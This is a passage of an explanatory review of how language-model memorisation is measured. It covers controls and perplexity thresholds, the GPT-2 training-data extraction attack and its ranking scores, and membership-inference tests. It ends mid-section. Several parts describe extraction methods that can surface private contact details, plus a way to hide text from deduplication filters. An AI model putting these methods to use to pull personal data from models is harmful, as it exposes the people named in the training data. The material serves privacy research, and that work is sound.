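| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of that test | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to pass at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| The same threshold as a perplexity | 1.005 | 1.26 |
| Training passages above the threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

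The first two rows are for greedy decoding and the others for top-k sampling with k = 40. With 10-token suffixes, the false-positive rate (1.84%) is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate (7.54%). Someone who tested only the training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced just one control, which contained older text that was probably in the training data.

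Under greedy decoding, 50-token suffixes give a tenth as many matches as 10-token suffixes, but they give more than twice as much evidence of memorisation once the tester accounts for how predictable the text is. Models often guess 10 tokens of ordinary prose correctly, so a 10-token suffix suggests memorisation only if the model is almost certain to produce it. When the suffix was a single token, OLMo 2 predicted it correctly for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls. Models almost never guess 50 tokens of unseen prose, so a 50-token suffix can suggest memorisation even if the model has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it.

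Whether a perplexity is low enough to prove memorisation depends on the length of the suffix. In this test, a perplexity of 1.2 is good evidence of memorisation for a 50-token suffix but very poor evidence for a 10-token one.

Even a short string can be strong evidence of memorisation if it is hard to guess. A random ten-digit phone number is one of ten billion possibilities, so a model that has not memorised it will almost never produce it on the first try. Ten tokens of an encyclopedia entry are weaker evidence if they contain only a date and a stock phrase. The length of a match matters mainly because longer text usually has more points where a model that had not memorised it would produce something different.

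The same method can separate memorisation from larger models' better general predictions. Cooper and colleagues tested three sizes of OLMo 2 on the same passages, using plain sampling and a separate threshold for each model. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, they found memorisation in 2.7% of the passages for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.7% for both the 13-billion and 32-billion models. At a rate of 1%, the figures were 7.6%, 9.1% and 11.4%, in order of size. Larger models seem to memorise more, although the two largest did not differ at the stricter rate.

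### How much of one document has a model memorised?

The Wikipedia experiment measures how often memorisation occurs in a large group of passages. To examine single documents, Cooper and colleagues tested four books from Llama 3.1's training data. They matched each with a book the same author published after the December 2023 training cutoff.

They scored every position in both books, using the 50 tokens before it as the prefix and the 50 after it as the suffix. The highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten, became the threshold for the older one. Any passage above it was more probable than everything the same author had written in the unseen book. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter version:

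| Book in the training data | Threshold | Threshold as a perplexity | Share of the book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 2.6 | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 3.5 | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 3.0 | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | 3.0 | almost none |

A perplexity of 2.6 or 3.5 was low by the standard of the corresponding unseen book, where no 50-token passage had a lower one, apart from quotations that the researchers had removed. The results depend little on passages that barely passed. When Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold 100,000-fold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 46.4% of *The Hunger Games* still passed.

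*Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but only one of its passages scored above the highest-scoring passage in the unseen book. This test can therefore detect almost nothing even when a model has trained on an entire book.

These thresholds do not guarantee a particular false-positive rate. The passages overlap heavily and come from a single control book, so they are not independent samples from a larger population. Another novel by the same author might contain a more predictable passage, which would raise the threshold.

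### Memorised passages that nobody could extract

A passage can have a probability of 10⁻²¹, much higher than the model assigns to unseen text, and still never appear in its output. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

For this reason, Cooper and colleagues count a memorised passage as extractable only if it would appear within a realistic number of attempts. Their example is 100,000 attempts with a 95% chance of success. Within that limit, an attacker could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, although the model had memorised at least 68.5% of it.

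Sampling 100,000 times is enough to extract a 50-token suffix if its perplexity is no higher than about 1.23. Passages from this book with a perplexity between 1.23 and 2.6 are therefore memorised but too unlikely to be extracted this way. Ordinary unseen prose has a far higher perplexity than these passages.

The 12.3% figure depends on the extraction method. It rose to 18.7% when the researchers also counted copies with up to five edits. Beam search recovered some passages, making up 1.8% of the book, that 100,000 samples would probably have missed.

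Morris and colleagues found the same kind of gap in small models they trained on web text. In some cases, a simple loss threshold separated training passages from unseen ones almost perfectly (a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance), even though greedy decoding could not extract any of the training passages.

A passage in this gap poses less of a privacy risk than one the model produces after ten attempts. But a phone number inside the passage may be much easier to extract than the whole passage, as the earlier contact line example showed.

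### Can models reproduce text they never saw?

Some researchers doubt that reproducing a passage shows memorisation. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can answer a sum it has never seen. A model that correctly gives the 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 may have calculated them rather than recalled them.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can complete text that has been deleted from their training data. They first trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages. When given the first 25 tokens of every document, it correctly produced the next 25 for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the training data and retrained from scratch. Across the model sizes they tried, the new models could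 still complete up to about 40% of the deleted sequences.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment in their OLMo 2 training run. Their model completed 74.4% of the sequences, although it had never seen any of them word for word.

Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the deleted sequences that models could still reproduce and searched the original training data for similar text. Every sampled sequence had near-duplicates that the exact filter had missed, so these cases don't show that a model can produce a verbatim copy without training on similar text. With a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a deleted sequence, models could still reproduce only about 1% of the deleted sequences. A larger share of these were patterns that a model could continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers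 found no case in which a model had independently composed a distinctive passage.

They also showed how to hide a text from this kind of filter. They took recent passages of about 1,000 characters, made up to 2,000 altered copies of each, and fine-tuned models on the copies. In some experiments they replaced half the tokens in each copy with random ones, and in others they randomly switched letters between upper and lower case. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original, but many of the models could then recite it. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could do this when half the tokens in each copy had been replaced, because different copies kept different tokens and together they contained the whole text.

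Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates count as training data, so a model that completes a text after training on a near-copy has still memorised it. Liu and colleagues' findings support this, since near-copies explained every survivor they searched for. Their experiments are good evidence that a search for exact matches cannot show whether a text was in the training data, but weak evidence that models reproduce long, distinctive passages by chance.

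The reply works less well against Morris and colleagues, because they did compare training text with unseen text. As described earlier, they found that small models completed passages from both groups at almost the same rate, and the method of Cooper and colleagues would also treat equal rates as no evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates from the unseen group, which could have raised its rate and hidden some memorisation. Still, the two papers disagree less about method than their conclusions suggest. Both treat a copied passage as no evidence of memorisation until someone has checked how often the model produces comparable text it never saw.

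A related argument, that a language model is like a monkey at a typewriter that will eventually type any text, is weak because extractable passages are far more probable than random typing would make them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random typing would produce a given 50-token passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰. In the book experiment, the most predictable passage of unseen prose reached at most about 10⁻²¹, while a passage that someone could extract within 100,000 attempts has a probability of at least 3 × 10⁻⁵. Good general prediction explains the improvement from 10⁻²⁵⁰ to 10⁻²¹, but not the remaining 16 orders of magnitude.

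### The limits of matching

A matched comparison needs controls that the model has never seen and that are as predictable as the candidate texts. The comparison can understate memorisation if the model has seen the controls, and overstate it if the controls are less predictable than the candidates.

If some controls were in the training data, they may score very highly and raise the threshold, so the test misses real memorisation. This can happen even with recently published controls, because new text often quotes old text. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older material. At the strictest setting, with a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, removing those 12 raised the measured memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Among the books, the control for *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and the researchers had to remove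 those quotations before they could set a threshold.

If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the test gives too many false positives. New Wikipedia entries may have this problem when used as controls, since many describe people and events that are absent from the training data. A candidate can also be much more predictable than the rest of its group. A page that counts in Roman numerals would easily pass a threshold set with ordinary prose, even if the page was not in the training data. The guaranteed false-positive rate holds only for candidates that resemble the controls, so it does not apply when a tester picks out a passage because it is oddly predictable and then tests it against the threshold.

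Sometimes no closely matched comparison text exists. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes. There will be no new stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester has to use other detective fiction and say so. The Enron emails raise the same difficulty because employees stopped writing them long ago. Hayes and colleagues used spam-test emails as a comparison, but different people wrote those about different subjects.

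Controls are in some ways easier to create for personal details than for prose, because a tester can generate thousands of fake phone numbers in the same format as the real one. This works when the digits are random. An email address, however, often contains its owner's name, so a model given the name in the prompt may guess the address without having memorised it. A fair control therefore needs a prompt that is equally helpful.

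## How does perplexity pick out memorised text among a model's outputs?

A matched comparison starts with a passage that someone already suspects a model has memorised. An attacker without access to the training data has no such passage. They can generate hundreds of thousands of outputs from the model, but most will be new text, and there are too many to check by hand. They need a score that ranks memorised text near the top.

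Picking out memorised text is a form of membership inference, deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Low perplexity, the obvious score to try, worked badly until researchers corrected it for how predictable each text was.

### The attack on GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 but not its training data, 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The model suited Carlini and colleagues because they could not accidentally design their attack around training data they had not seen, and any training text they extracted would already be public.

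Carlini et al. (2021) first generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each from the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They used no prompt and top-k sampling with k = 40, then sorted the samples by perplexity. Those with the lowest perplexity included the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site called Vaughn Live. Several hundred samples were copies of those guidelines. The researchers also found some well-known people's email addresses and Twitter handles, but all the memorised text they identified this way had probably appeared in the training data many times.

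To get more variety, they generated two more sets of 200,000 samples. For one, they started at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens. The high temperature produces unusual openings, and the lower one lets the model continue a memorised passage once it has started one. For the other, they prompted the model with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages, which they collected differently from GPT-2's training data to limit overlap.

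The researchers ranked each set by six scores, which gave 18 rankings. From the top 1,000 samples in each ranking they picked 100, skipping near-copies and favouring those ranked highest, so that about half came from the top 250. They searched the web for text from each of the 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI checked them against the original training data. They confirmed 604 distinct memorised samples.

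### Why the lowest perplexities were misleading

When the researchers ranked samples by perplexity alone, they confirmed only 9 of the 100 candidates from the first set and 3 of the 100 from the temperature set as memorised. Most of the false positives were repetitive, such as "I love you" repeated many times. Once a model has written a phrase several times, it predicts the next repetition with near certainty, even though people rarely write like that. Other samples with low perplexity contained very common text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100.

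Sorting makes the problem worse because the top 1,000 places hold only 0.5% of the samples. Repetitive text can fill most of those places even if it is a small part of the output.

Perplexity worked better on the samples generated with web prompts, where 39 of the 100 candidates were memorised. The prompts probably steered the model away from the few texts it tends to produce without a prompt.

### What each correction cancels

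The remedy is to compare a text's perplexity with another estimate of how predictable the text is. Carlini and colleagues tried three sources for that estimate: a compression program, a smaller model and a lowercased copy of the text. Their remaining score deals with a different problem, which is that averaging over a whole text can hide a short memorised passage.

The compressed-size score divides the logarithm of the model's perplexity by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common library that replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its previous occurrence. zlib can shrink "I love you. I love you." this way, but it has no training data, so it can't predict a stranger's phone number. Repetitive text has both low perplexity and a small compressed size, so it doesn't stand out as it would on perplexity alone. A low score means the model predicts the text easily even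 though zlib compresses it poorly.

One score divides the logarithm of the large model's perplexity by the logarithm of a smaller GPT-2 model's perplexity. The smaller model has about 120 million or 340 million parameters. It can also predict repetition, counting and well-known licences, so these don't get a low score. A low score should instead pick out text that only the larger model had the capacity to memorise.

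Carlini and colleagues had good evidence that larger models memorise text that smaller ones don't. They found a web page in the training data that repeated Reddit links, some hundreds of times. In 10,000 attempts, the largest model produced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest produced none. Even when the researchers supplied the random six-character code in each link and used a more thorough search, the smallest model completed only the link that occurred 359 times. Comparing the two models' perplexities therefore misses a secret repeated so often that both memorise it, because both assign it low perplexity.

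**Lowercased text.** The researchers divided the model's perplexity on a sample by its perplexity on the same sample in lowercase. Lowercasing can make a memorised headline much harder for the model to predict, but it should have less effect on text that is predictable for other reasons. The score works poorly for phone numbers because digits have no lowercase form, so it depends on capitals in the surrounding words.

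The **best 50-token window** score is the lowest perplexity of any 50 consecutive tokens in a sample, so new text elsewhere in the sample doesn't affect it. It helps detect long memorised passages but is less useful for short ones. In the earlier example of a page with a 12-token contact line, the perplexity was 7.1 for the whole page and would be about 5 for the best window. Repetitive text also still gets a low score.

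### A worked example

Suppose a model assigns the same perplexity, 1.2, to three of its outputs, each 40 tokens long. The first is "I love you." repeated ten times. The second is a contact line with a private person's name, postal address, phone number and email address. The third is a sentence from a common software licence. The numbers are invented, but the compressed sizes are realistic.

The average loss is log₂(1.2), or 0.263 bits per token, which makes 10.5 bits for each output. The compression score is

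$$\text{score}=\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{\text{compressed size in bits}}$$

The smaller-model score is the logarithm of 1.2 divided by the logarithm of the smaller model's perplexity. For both scores, lower is more suspicious.

| Output | Compressed size (bits) | Compression score | Smaller model's perplexity | Smaller-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you." ten times | 176 | 0.060 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
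| Contact line | 960 | 0.011 | 15 | 0.07 |
| Licence sentence | 1,040 | 0.010 | 1.3 | 0.69 |

Perplexity cannot separate the repeated phrase, the licence sentence and the contact line. The compression score is more than five times as high for the repeated phrase as for the contact line, so the phrase drops down the ranking. The licence sentence stays at the top because it contains no repetition and zlib has no built-in knowledge of software licences. Comparison with a smaller model removes the licence sentence too, leaving only the contact line.

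The formula above uses the total loss, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) does. Carlini and colleagues used the average loss per token, which did not affect their rankings because all their samples had the same number of tokens. When texts differ in length, using the average favours long texts, because the compressed size grows with length and the average loss does not.

### Which scores found what

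The table shows how many of the 100 candidates the researchers confirmed for each combination of score and sampling method:

| Score | No prompt | High starting temperature | Web prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Smaller model (about 120 million parameters) | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Smaller model (about 340 million parameters) | 38 | 33 | 45 |
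| Lowercased text | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Best 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |

Every other score did better than perplexity alone. Compression found the most confirmed samples in all three sets, but these tended to be common text such as news headlines and licences, as expected from the worked example. Only one was a "high-entropy" string, a random-looking sequence such as an identification code. The scores using the smaller models found 13 and 10 of these. Lowercasing mostly found headlines and error logs, which have unusual capitals.

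The number of confirmed samples is a poor way to choose a score for assessing privacy risk. The score with the most confirmed samples was among the worst at finding random codes, which resemble phone numbers and passwords more than headlines do. An attacker can use several scores, since they find different memorised text.

The 604 samples are also only a small part of the training text that GPT-2 can produce, since the researchers could not check most of its output. Nasr and colleagues later had the same model write a billion tokens and compared them automatically with 9 terabytes of web text. 165,628 distinct 50-token sequences matched, though one long copied passage can contain many of these.

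### Personal information among the 604 samples

Carlini and colleagues found individuals' names in 46 of the memorised samples, not counting people in news stories. They found contact details, such as phone numbers, addresses and social media accounts, in 32 samples, half for businesses and half for private individuals. A sample can belong to both categories.

Of the 1,800 candidates that the scores picked out, 16 (about one in 110) contained a private person's contact details. An attacker would read these candidates rather than all 600,000 samples. Some of the personal material was also rare, such as the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in a single training document.

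Finding a memorised passage also makes it easier to extract again. The model did not reliably reproduce any of the 273 memorised samples from the web prompts when the researchers reused the original prompt, but it did reliably reproduce nearly all of them when given the text leading up to the memorised part.

Memorised details can also end up in false statements. GPT-2 wrote a news story about a real 2013 murder and attributed the killing to someone who died in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. Both details came from its training data, but no training document contained both. A score that detects copied text might well flag such a story, and the attacker couldn't tell from the score that the accusation was invented.

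### How often are the scores right?

The GPT-2 study had to rely on web searches and OpenAI's help to check whether outputs came from the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested the compression, second-model and lowercase scores on models whose training data they could search. They generated text from a 345-million-parameter model and measured how well each score distinguished between 100-character sequences copied from the training data and 25,000 that were not.

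The measure of each score was its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen copied sequence gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC reached 0.90 for sequences that occurred many times in the training data, but was close to 0.5 for all three scores when sequences occurred only once.

The second result is less reassuring than it looks. When the researchers set the threshold so that only 0.1% of new sequences passed, the comparison with a second model still caught 10% of the copied sequences that occurred once. Random guessing would have caught 0.1%. So most such sequences look like any other text, but a minority stand out strongly, and an average measure like the AUROC hides them. (Some may have had near-copies in the training data.)

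Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% leaves the attacker with many false alarms, because only about one in 1,000 generated sequences was copied. In a million sequences, about 1,000 are copied and 999,000 are new, and the test wrongly flags 999 of the new ones. If it catches 60% of the copied sequences, its best rate for heavily repeated text, then 600 of the 1,599 flagged sequences (38%) are copied. At the 10% rate for text seen once, the share is 9%, which is still about 90 times the share among outputs picked at random.

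Carlini and colleagues got up to 67%, but their test was easier to pass because they looked only at the top of each ranking and counted a 256-token sample as memorised if any substantial part of it was copied.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested the scores on a larger model trained on deduplicated data. The compression and lowercase scores performed considerably worse, while the comparison with a second model worked almost as well as before. This fits the kinds of text each score found in GPT-2's output.

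In 2023, Nasr and colleagues applied the compression score to outputs from an attack on ChatGPT. They reported that over 30% of the outputs the score selected were on the web, or 15% if they counted only matches in their own 9-terabyte collection. They call this high precision. However, they had searched the web for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, which is also about 30%, so these figures don't show how much better the score did than random selection from the same outputs.

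### Have newer scores done better?

Researchers have since proposed many replacements for these scores, but the gains on generated text have been small. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, compared eleven scores on an easier version of the problem, where the attacker already has the start of a training passage. They took 1,000 passages that each occurred once in the Pile, gave a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model the first 50 tokens of each, and generated 20 candidates for the next 50. They then used each score to try to pick out the true suffix.

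The candidate with the lowest perplexity was correct for 50.8% of the passages. The best of the other scores picked the correct candidate for 51.0%, compression for 50.1% and lowercasing for 43.7%. The corrections that helped so much with GPT-2 help little here, probably because all the candidates continue the same text and are about equally predictable. The test also used passages chosen to be fairly easy to extract, so an attacker would probably do worse on other text.

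About half of the chosen suffixes were wrong, so the researchers also tested whether an attacker could use a score to identify the correct ones. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.83. The best score, which the researchers devised, compares the model's loss on a suffix with and without its prefix, and it reached 0.88. A stock phrase is fairly predictable either way, but a memorised suffix should become far more predictable when its prefix is present.

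An attacker willing to keep 5% of the wrong suffixes would keep 37% of the correct ones using perplexity and 41% using the new score. With either method, nearly nine in ten of the suffixes kept would be correct.

Al Sahili and colleagues got a slightly higher AUROC, 0.91, by training a classifier on all the scores together, but this requires examples that the attacker already knows to be right or wrong. Barmina and colleagues point out that detection methods based on token probabilities usually need text known to be in the training data and text known not to be in order to set their threshold, and an attacker without the training data doesn't have these examples.

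Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on emails and had them complete the phone numbers. Perplexity alone separated the right numbers from the wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.91 for both models. Unsurprisingly, compression did no better, since phone numbers in the same format compress to about the same size.

In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the patterns in a model's attention layers and on how slight changes to the text affect them. They then repeated the GPT-2 experiment with 14,000 web prompts, replacing the manual searches with an automatic measure of how closely each output matched the real continuation of the web page. The correlation with this measure was 0.48 for the classifier's score, 0.32 for the compression score and 0.05 for the smaller-model score. For perplexity it was −0.21, which is negative as expected because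 memorised text has low perplexity.

This looks like a real improvement, but the measure is a rough proxy for memorisation. It does not count text copied from any other page, and it gives high scores to text that is simply common. Zaree and colleagues point out that one output, an alphabetical list of countries, received the highest possible score from their classifier. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, so it cannot be used through an ordinary chat service.

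Repetitive outputs also remain a problem. *Retracing the Past* (2025), which tests a newer way of making models produce training data, uses a separate filter to remove them before counting anything as memorised.

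## Can low perplexity show that a document was in the training data?

The GPT-2 attack uses scores to sort text that the model has written. Membership inference can also start with an existing document, such as a letter or a medical record, and test whether a model was trained on it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, before large language models existed. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, and finding that someone's record is in such a dataset can reveal that they were a patient. A reliable test would expose facts like that, but it would also help people show that a developer had used their text without permission.

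Training on a document lowers its perplexity, but for most documents in a large model's training data, the drop is too small to be much evidence that the model was trained on them.

### Four ways to test a document

The loss test classifies a document as training data if the model's average loss per token falls below a threshold, which is equivalent to a cut-off on perplexity. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, point out that such tests cannot reliably distinguish unseen text that is easy to predict from training text that is hard to predict.

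The reference test subtracts the loss of a second model:

$$\text{score}(x)=\mathcal{L}(x;M)-\mathcal{L}(x;M_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose a model was trained on a letter full of unusual names, and the reference model was not. The model's loss on the letter is 2.9 per token, while the reference model's is 3.2. Both have a loss of 1.2 on a standard tenancy agreement that neither was trained on. The loss test wrongly identifies the agreement as training data because its loss is lower than the letter's. The reference test correctly identifies the letter because the model's loss on it is lower than the reference model's. However, it is hard to find a reference model trained on similar text but not on the same documents, because most developers collect their data from the same web.

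*Min-K% Prob*, introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a document. With K = 20, these are the 20 least likely tokens in a 100-token document. An unseen document usually contains a few words that the model gives a low probability, and training on the document should raise that probability. But an unseen document made of common words also has few unlikely tokens, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that Min-K% tends to label such text as training data.

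*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues that the clearest evidence that a document was in a model's fine-tuning data comes from tokens where the model's first choice is still wrong. Tokens the model predicts correctly were usually likely before fine-tuning too, so their high probability is weaker evidence. Where the first choice is wrong, fine-tuning may still have raised the correct token's probability, but not enough to put it first.

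The neighbour test makes altered copies of the document, usually by having another language model swap some of the words for plausible alternatives. It then compares the original's loss with the average for n copies:

$$\text{score}(x)=\mathcal{L}(x;M)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}_i;M)$$

If the model has learned this exact wording, the original should be clearly more probable than its copies.

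### Why a good average can be useless as proof

Researchers often summarise these tests with the AUROC, the average measure used earlier, on which guessing scores 0.5. Someone who wants to accuse a developer instead needs the true-positive rate, which is the share of training documents that a test flags, measured at a threshold strict enough that the test hardly ever flags an unseen document.

Suppose two hypothetical tests are each run on 10,000 training documents and 10,000 unseen ones. Test A correctly identifies half of the unseen documents as unseen and ranks everything else at random. Test B identifies 5% of the training documents with certainty and ranks everything else at random. Each test's threshold is set so that it wrongly labels 10 unseen documents as training documents, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

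| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.525 |
| Unseen documents flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Training documents flagged | 20 | about 510 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 67% | 98% |

Test A performs much better on average, but a third of its positive results are false. Although Test B's average performance looks close to chance, it is the only one worth using as evidence in court. It is also more worrying for privacy, because it reliably exposes 500 people.

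Real tests often resemble Test A. Zaree and colleagues report that perplexity had an AUROC of 0.68 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on short Wikipedia texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 1.3% of the training texts, compared with 1% for random guessing.

### Near-chance results on pretrained models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran all four tests, plus the compression score from the GPT-2 attack, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training collection, the Pile, has a held-out portion from the same sources and period, which allows a fair comparison between training documents and held-out ones.

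For the largest model, the AUROC over the whole Pile ranged from 0.511 for the neighbour test to 0.558 for the reference test. GitHub code was the only source on which any test exceeded 0.6, with the compression score reaching 0.69. The tests worked slightly better on larger models and slightly worse when duplicates had been removed from the training data.

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that training leaves little trace of most documents, because developers train models on huge collections and usually use each document about once. Saved snapshots of Pythia support this. The tests worked best a few thousand steps into training and then got gradually worse, even though the researchers always tested documents from the latest 100 steps. The tests also worked better on models that had made several passes over their data.

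The other explanation is that unseen text is rarely completely new. In the held-out medical papers, 41% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data, as did 77% of those in the held-out code. A model can therefore have learned much of a document's text without being trained on that document.

This makes it unclear what counts as a "member". Duan and colleagues replaced one token in training documents with a random token and ran the loss test again. Even with a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of unseen documents, the test flagged none of the altered ones, although they still contained nearly all the same information. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) studied machine learning models more generally and found the opposite error, with tests often flagging unseen records that closely resembled a training record. A random token raises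 a text's loss because it is hard to predict, whereas a natural near-copy is about as easy to predict as the original. A positive result may therefore mean only that the model trained on something similar.

### Tests that detect dates

Before these results, several papers had reported an AUROC of 0.7 or more on pretrained models. Many had used text from after the model's training cutoff as their unseen text. For example, WikiMIA, a benchmark released with Min-K%, treats older Wikipedia pages as training text and newer ones as unseen.

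Duan and colleagues showed how much this matters by keeping the model and the training articles the same and changing only the unseen articles. These are the AUROCs for Pythia 12B:

| Test | Unseen articles from the same period | Same period, with little wording in common with the training data | Unseen articles from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
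| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Neighbour | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

The training articles all date from before March 2020, so the newer articles mention people and events absent from the training data. Only about 14% of the newer articles' seven-word sequences occurred in the training data, compared with over 30% for unseen articles from the same period as the training articles. The tests mostly detected new subject matter.

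Without using the model at all, a rule that marks any page mentioning 2023 as unseen would do fairly well on such a benchmark. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that simple rules of this kind could reliably separate seen from unseen texts in existing benchmarks. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, found strong differences between the two groups in every dataset it analysed whose texts were collected after the model's training.

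*FiMMIA* (2025) found the same flaw in most of the newer benchmarks it checked, and *Gap-K%* (2026) still uses WikiMIA as one of its two main tests. The attention-based classifier of Zaree and colleagues has an average AUROC of 0.99 on WikiMIA's shortest texts, but 0.73 on Wikipedia articles from Duan and colleagues' benchmark. Even 0.73 may overstate how well the classifier works, because perplexity alone scored 0.64 on those articles, close to the result in the table for unseen articles chosen to share little wording with the training data.

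The most careful benchmark so far is *OLMo-Detect*, published in October 2026. It matches seen and unseen texts on three characteristics, checks the unseen ones against the training data, and covers later stages of training as well as pretraining. The best of 18 methods had an AUROC of 0.68. Curated mathematical text was much easier to detect than anything else.

### What thousands of reference models can find

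The tests may fail only because they use so little compute. The strongest known tests train many reference models, some with the document and some without it, which is too expensive for almost anyone to do with a large language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on smaller models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web documents each.

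Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool, so any given document was in the training data of about half the models. To test a document against a new model, the researchers collected its loss under 128 reference models and fitted one bell curve to the models that had trained on it and another to those that had not. The score compares how well each curve explains the loss ℓ of the model under test:

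$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell)}$$

Suppose models trained on a letter have an average loss of 2.95 per token on it, models that never saw it average 3.00, and the losses in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. A loss of 2.94 is then about 79 times as likely from a model trained on the letter as from one that never saw it, so if the model under test has that loss, it is strong evidence of membership. Yet the model's perplexity on the letter is about 19 instead of 20, which isn't low, and nobody would notice the difference without the reference models.

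In practice, the curves overlap far more than this. When the researchers trained each model in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to its size, the best AUROC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model scored 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%, so more computing power would not have helped much.

Documents were easier to detect when they were repeated more often in training. For one model with 140 million parameters, the detection score rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. Documents seen late in training were also easier to detect than those seen early, which fits the evidence that models gradually forget.

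The test's results for individual documents were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues trained models on the same pool of data with different random seeds, and a document's chance of being correctly identified often moved from one side of 50% to the other. So two developers could train on the same letter in the same way and get opposite results from the test.

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what tests that use less compute could achieve in this setting. That claim may be too strong, because their score uses only the loss on the whole document. Rossi and colleagues kept the loss of every token and modelled how the losses rise and fall together. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, their test found up to 87.5 times as many training sequences as the whole-document version. Their language experiments used a small network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned model,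 so large pretrained models may not show a similar gain.

### Membership without extraction

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the documents that are easiest to detect are also the easiest to extract. For the 140-million-parameter model, they took the 1,000 documents with the highest membership scores from a pool of about 14 million. Of these, 713 were in the training data and 287 were not, which is a lot of errors for the very top of such a large ranking.

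The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each document and computed the probability of the next 50. The most extractable of the 713 documents would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, or about a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt. They found no correlation between membership scores and extraction.

For the letter in the example above, a drop in perplexity from 20 to 19 can be good evidence of membership if someone knows precisely what perplexity to expect without training on it. But at a perplexity of 19, the chance of generating a given 50-token passage is about 10⁻⁶⁴. A membership test can therefore succeed by measuring the change that training made, even when the resulting probability is too low for extraction.

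A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage must have trained on that passage or a near-copy of it, but the reverse does not hold. A model may train on a document without memorising anything specific about it. Even when a membership test correctly identifies a training document, the trace it detects may be far too faint for the text to be extracted.

This was one small model that saw each document once. A larger model trained on repeated data would have documents that are easy both to detect and to extract. Across broad kinds of text, the risks of detection and extraction seem to go together, since code is among the easiest material to detect and among the most often reproduced.

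### Why the extreme tail is different

How far a perplexity value should change someone's mind depends on how common that value is in each group:

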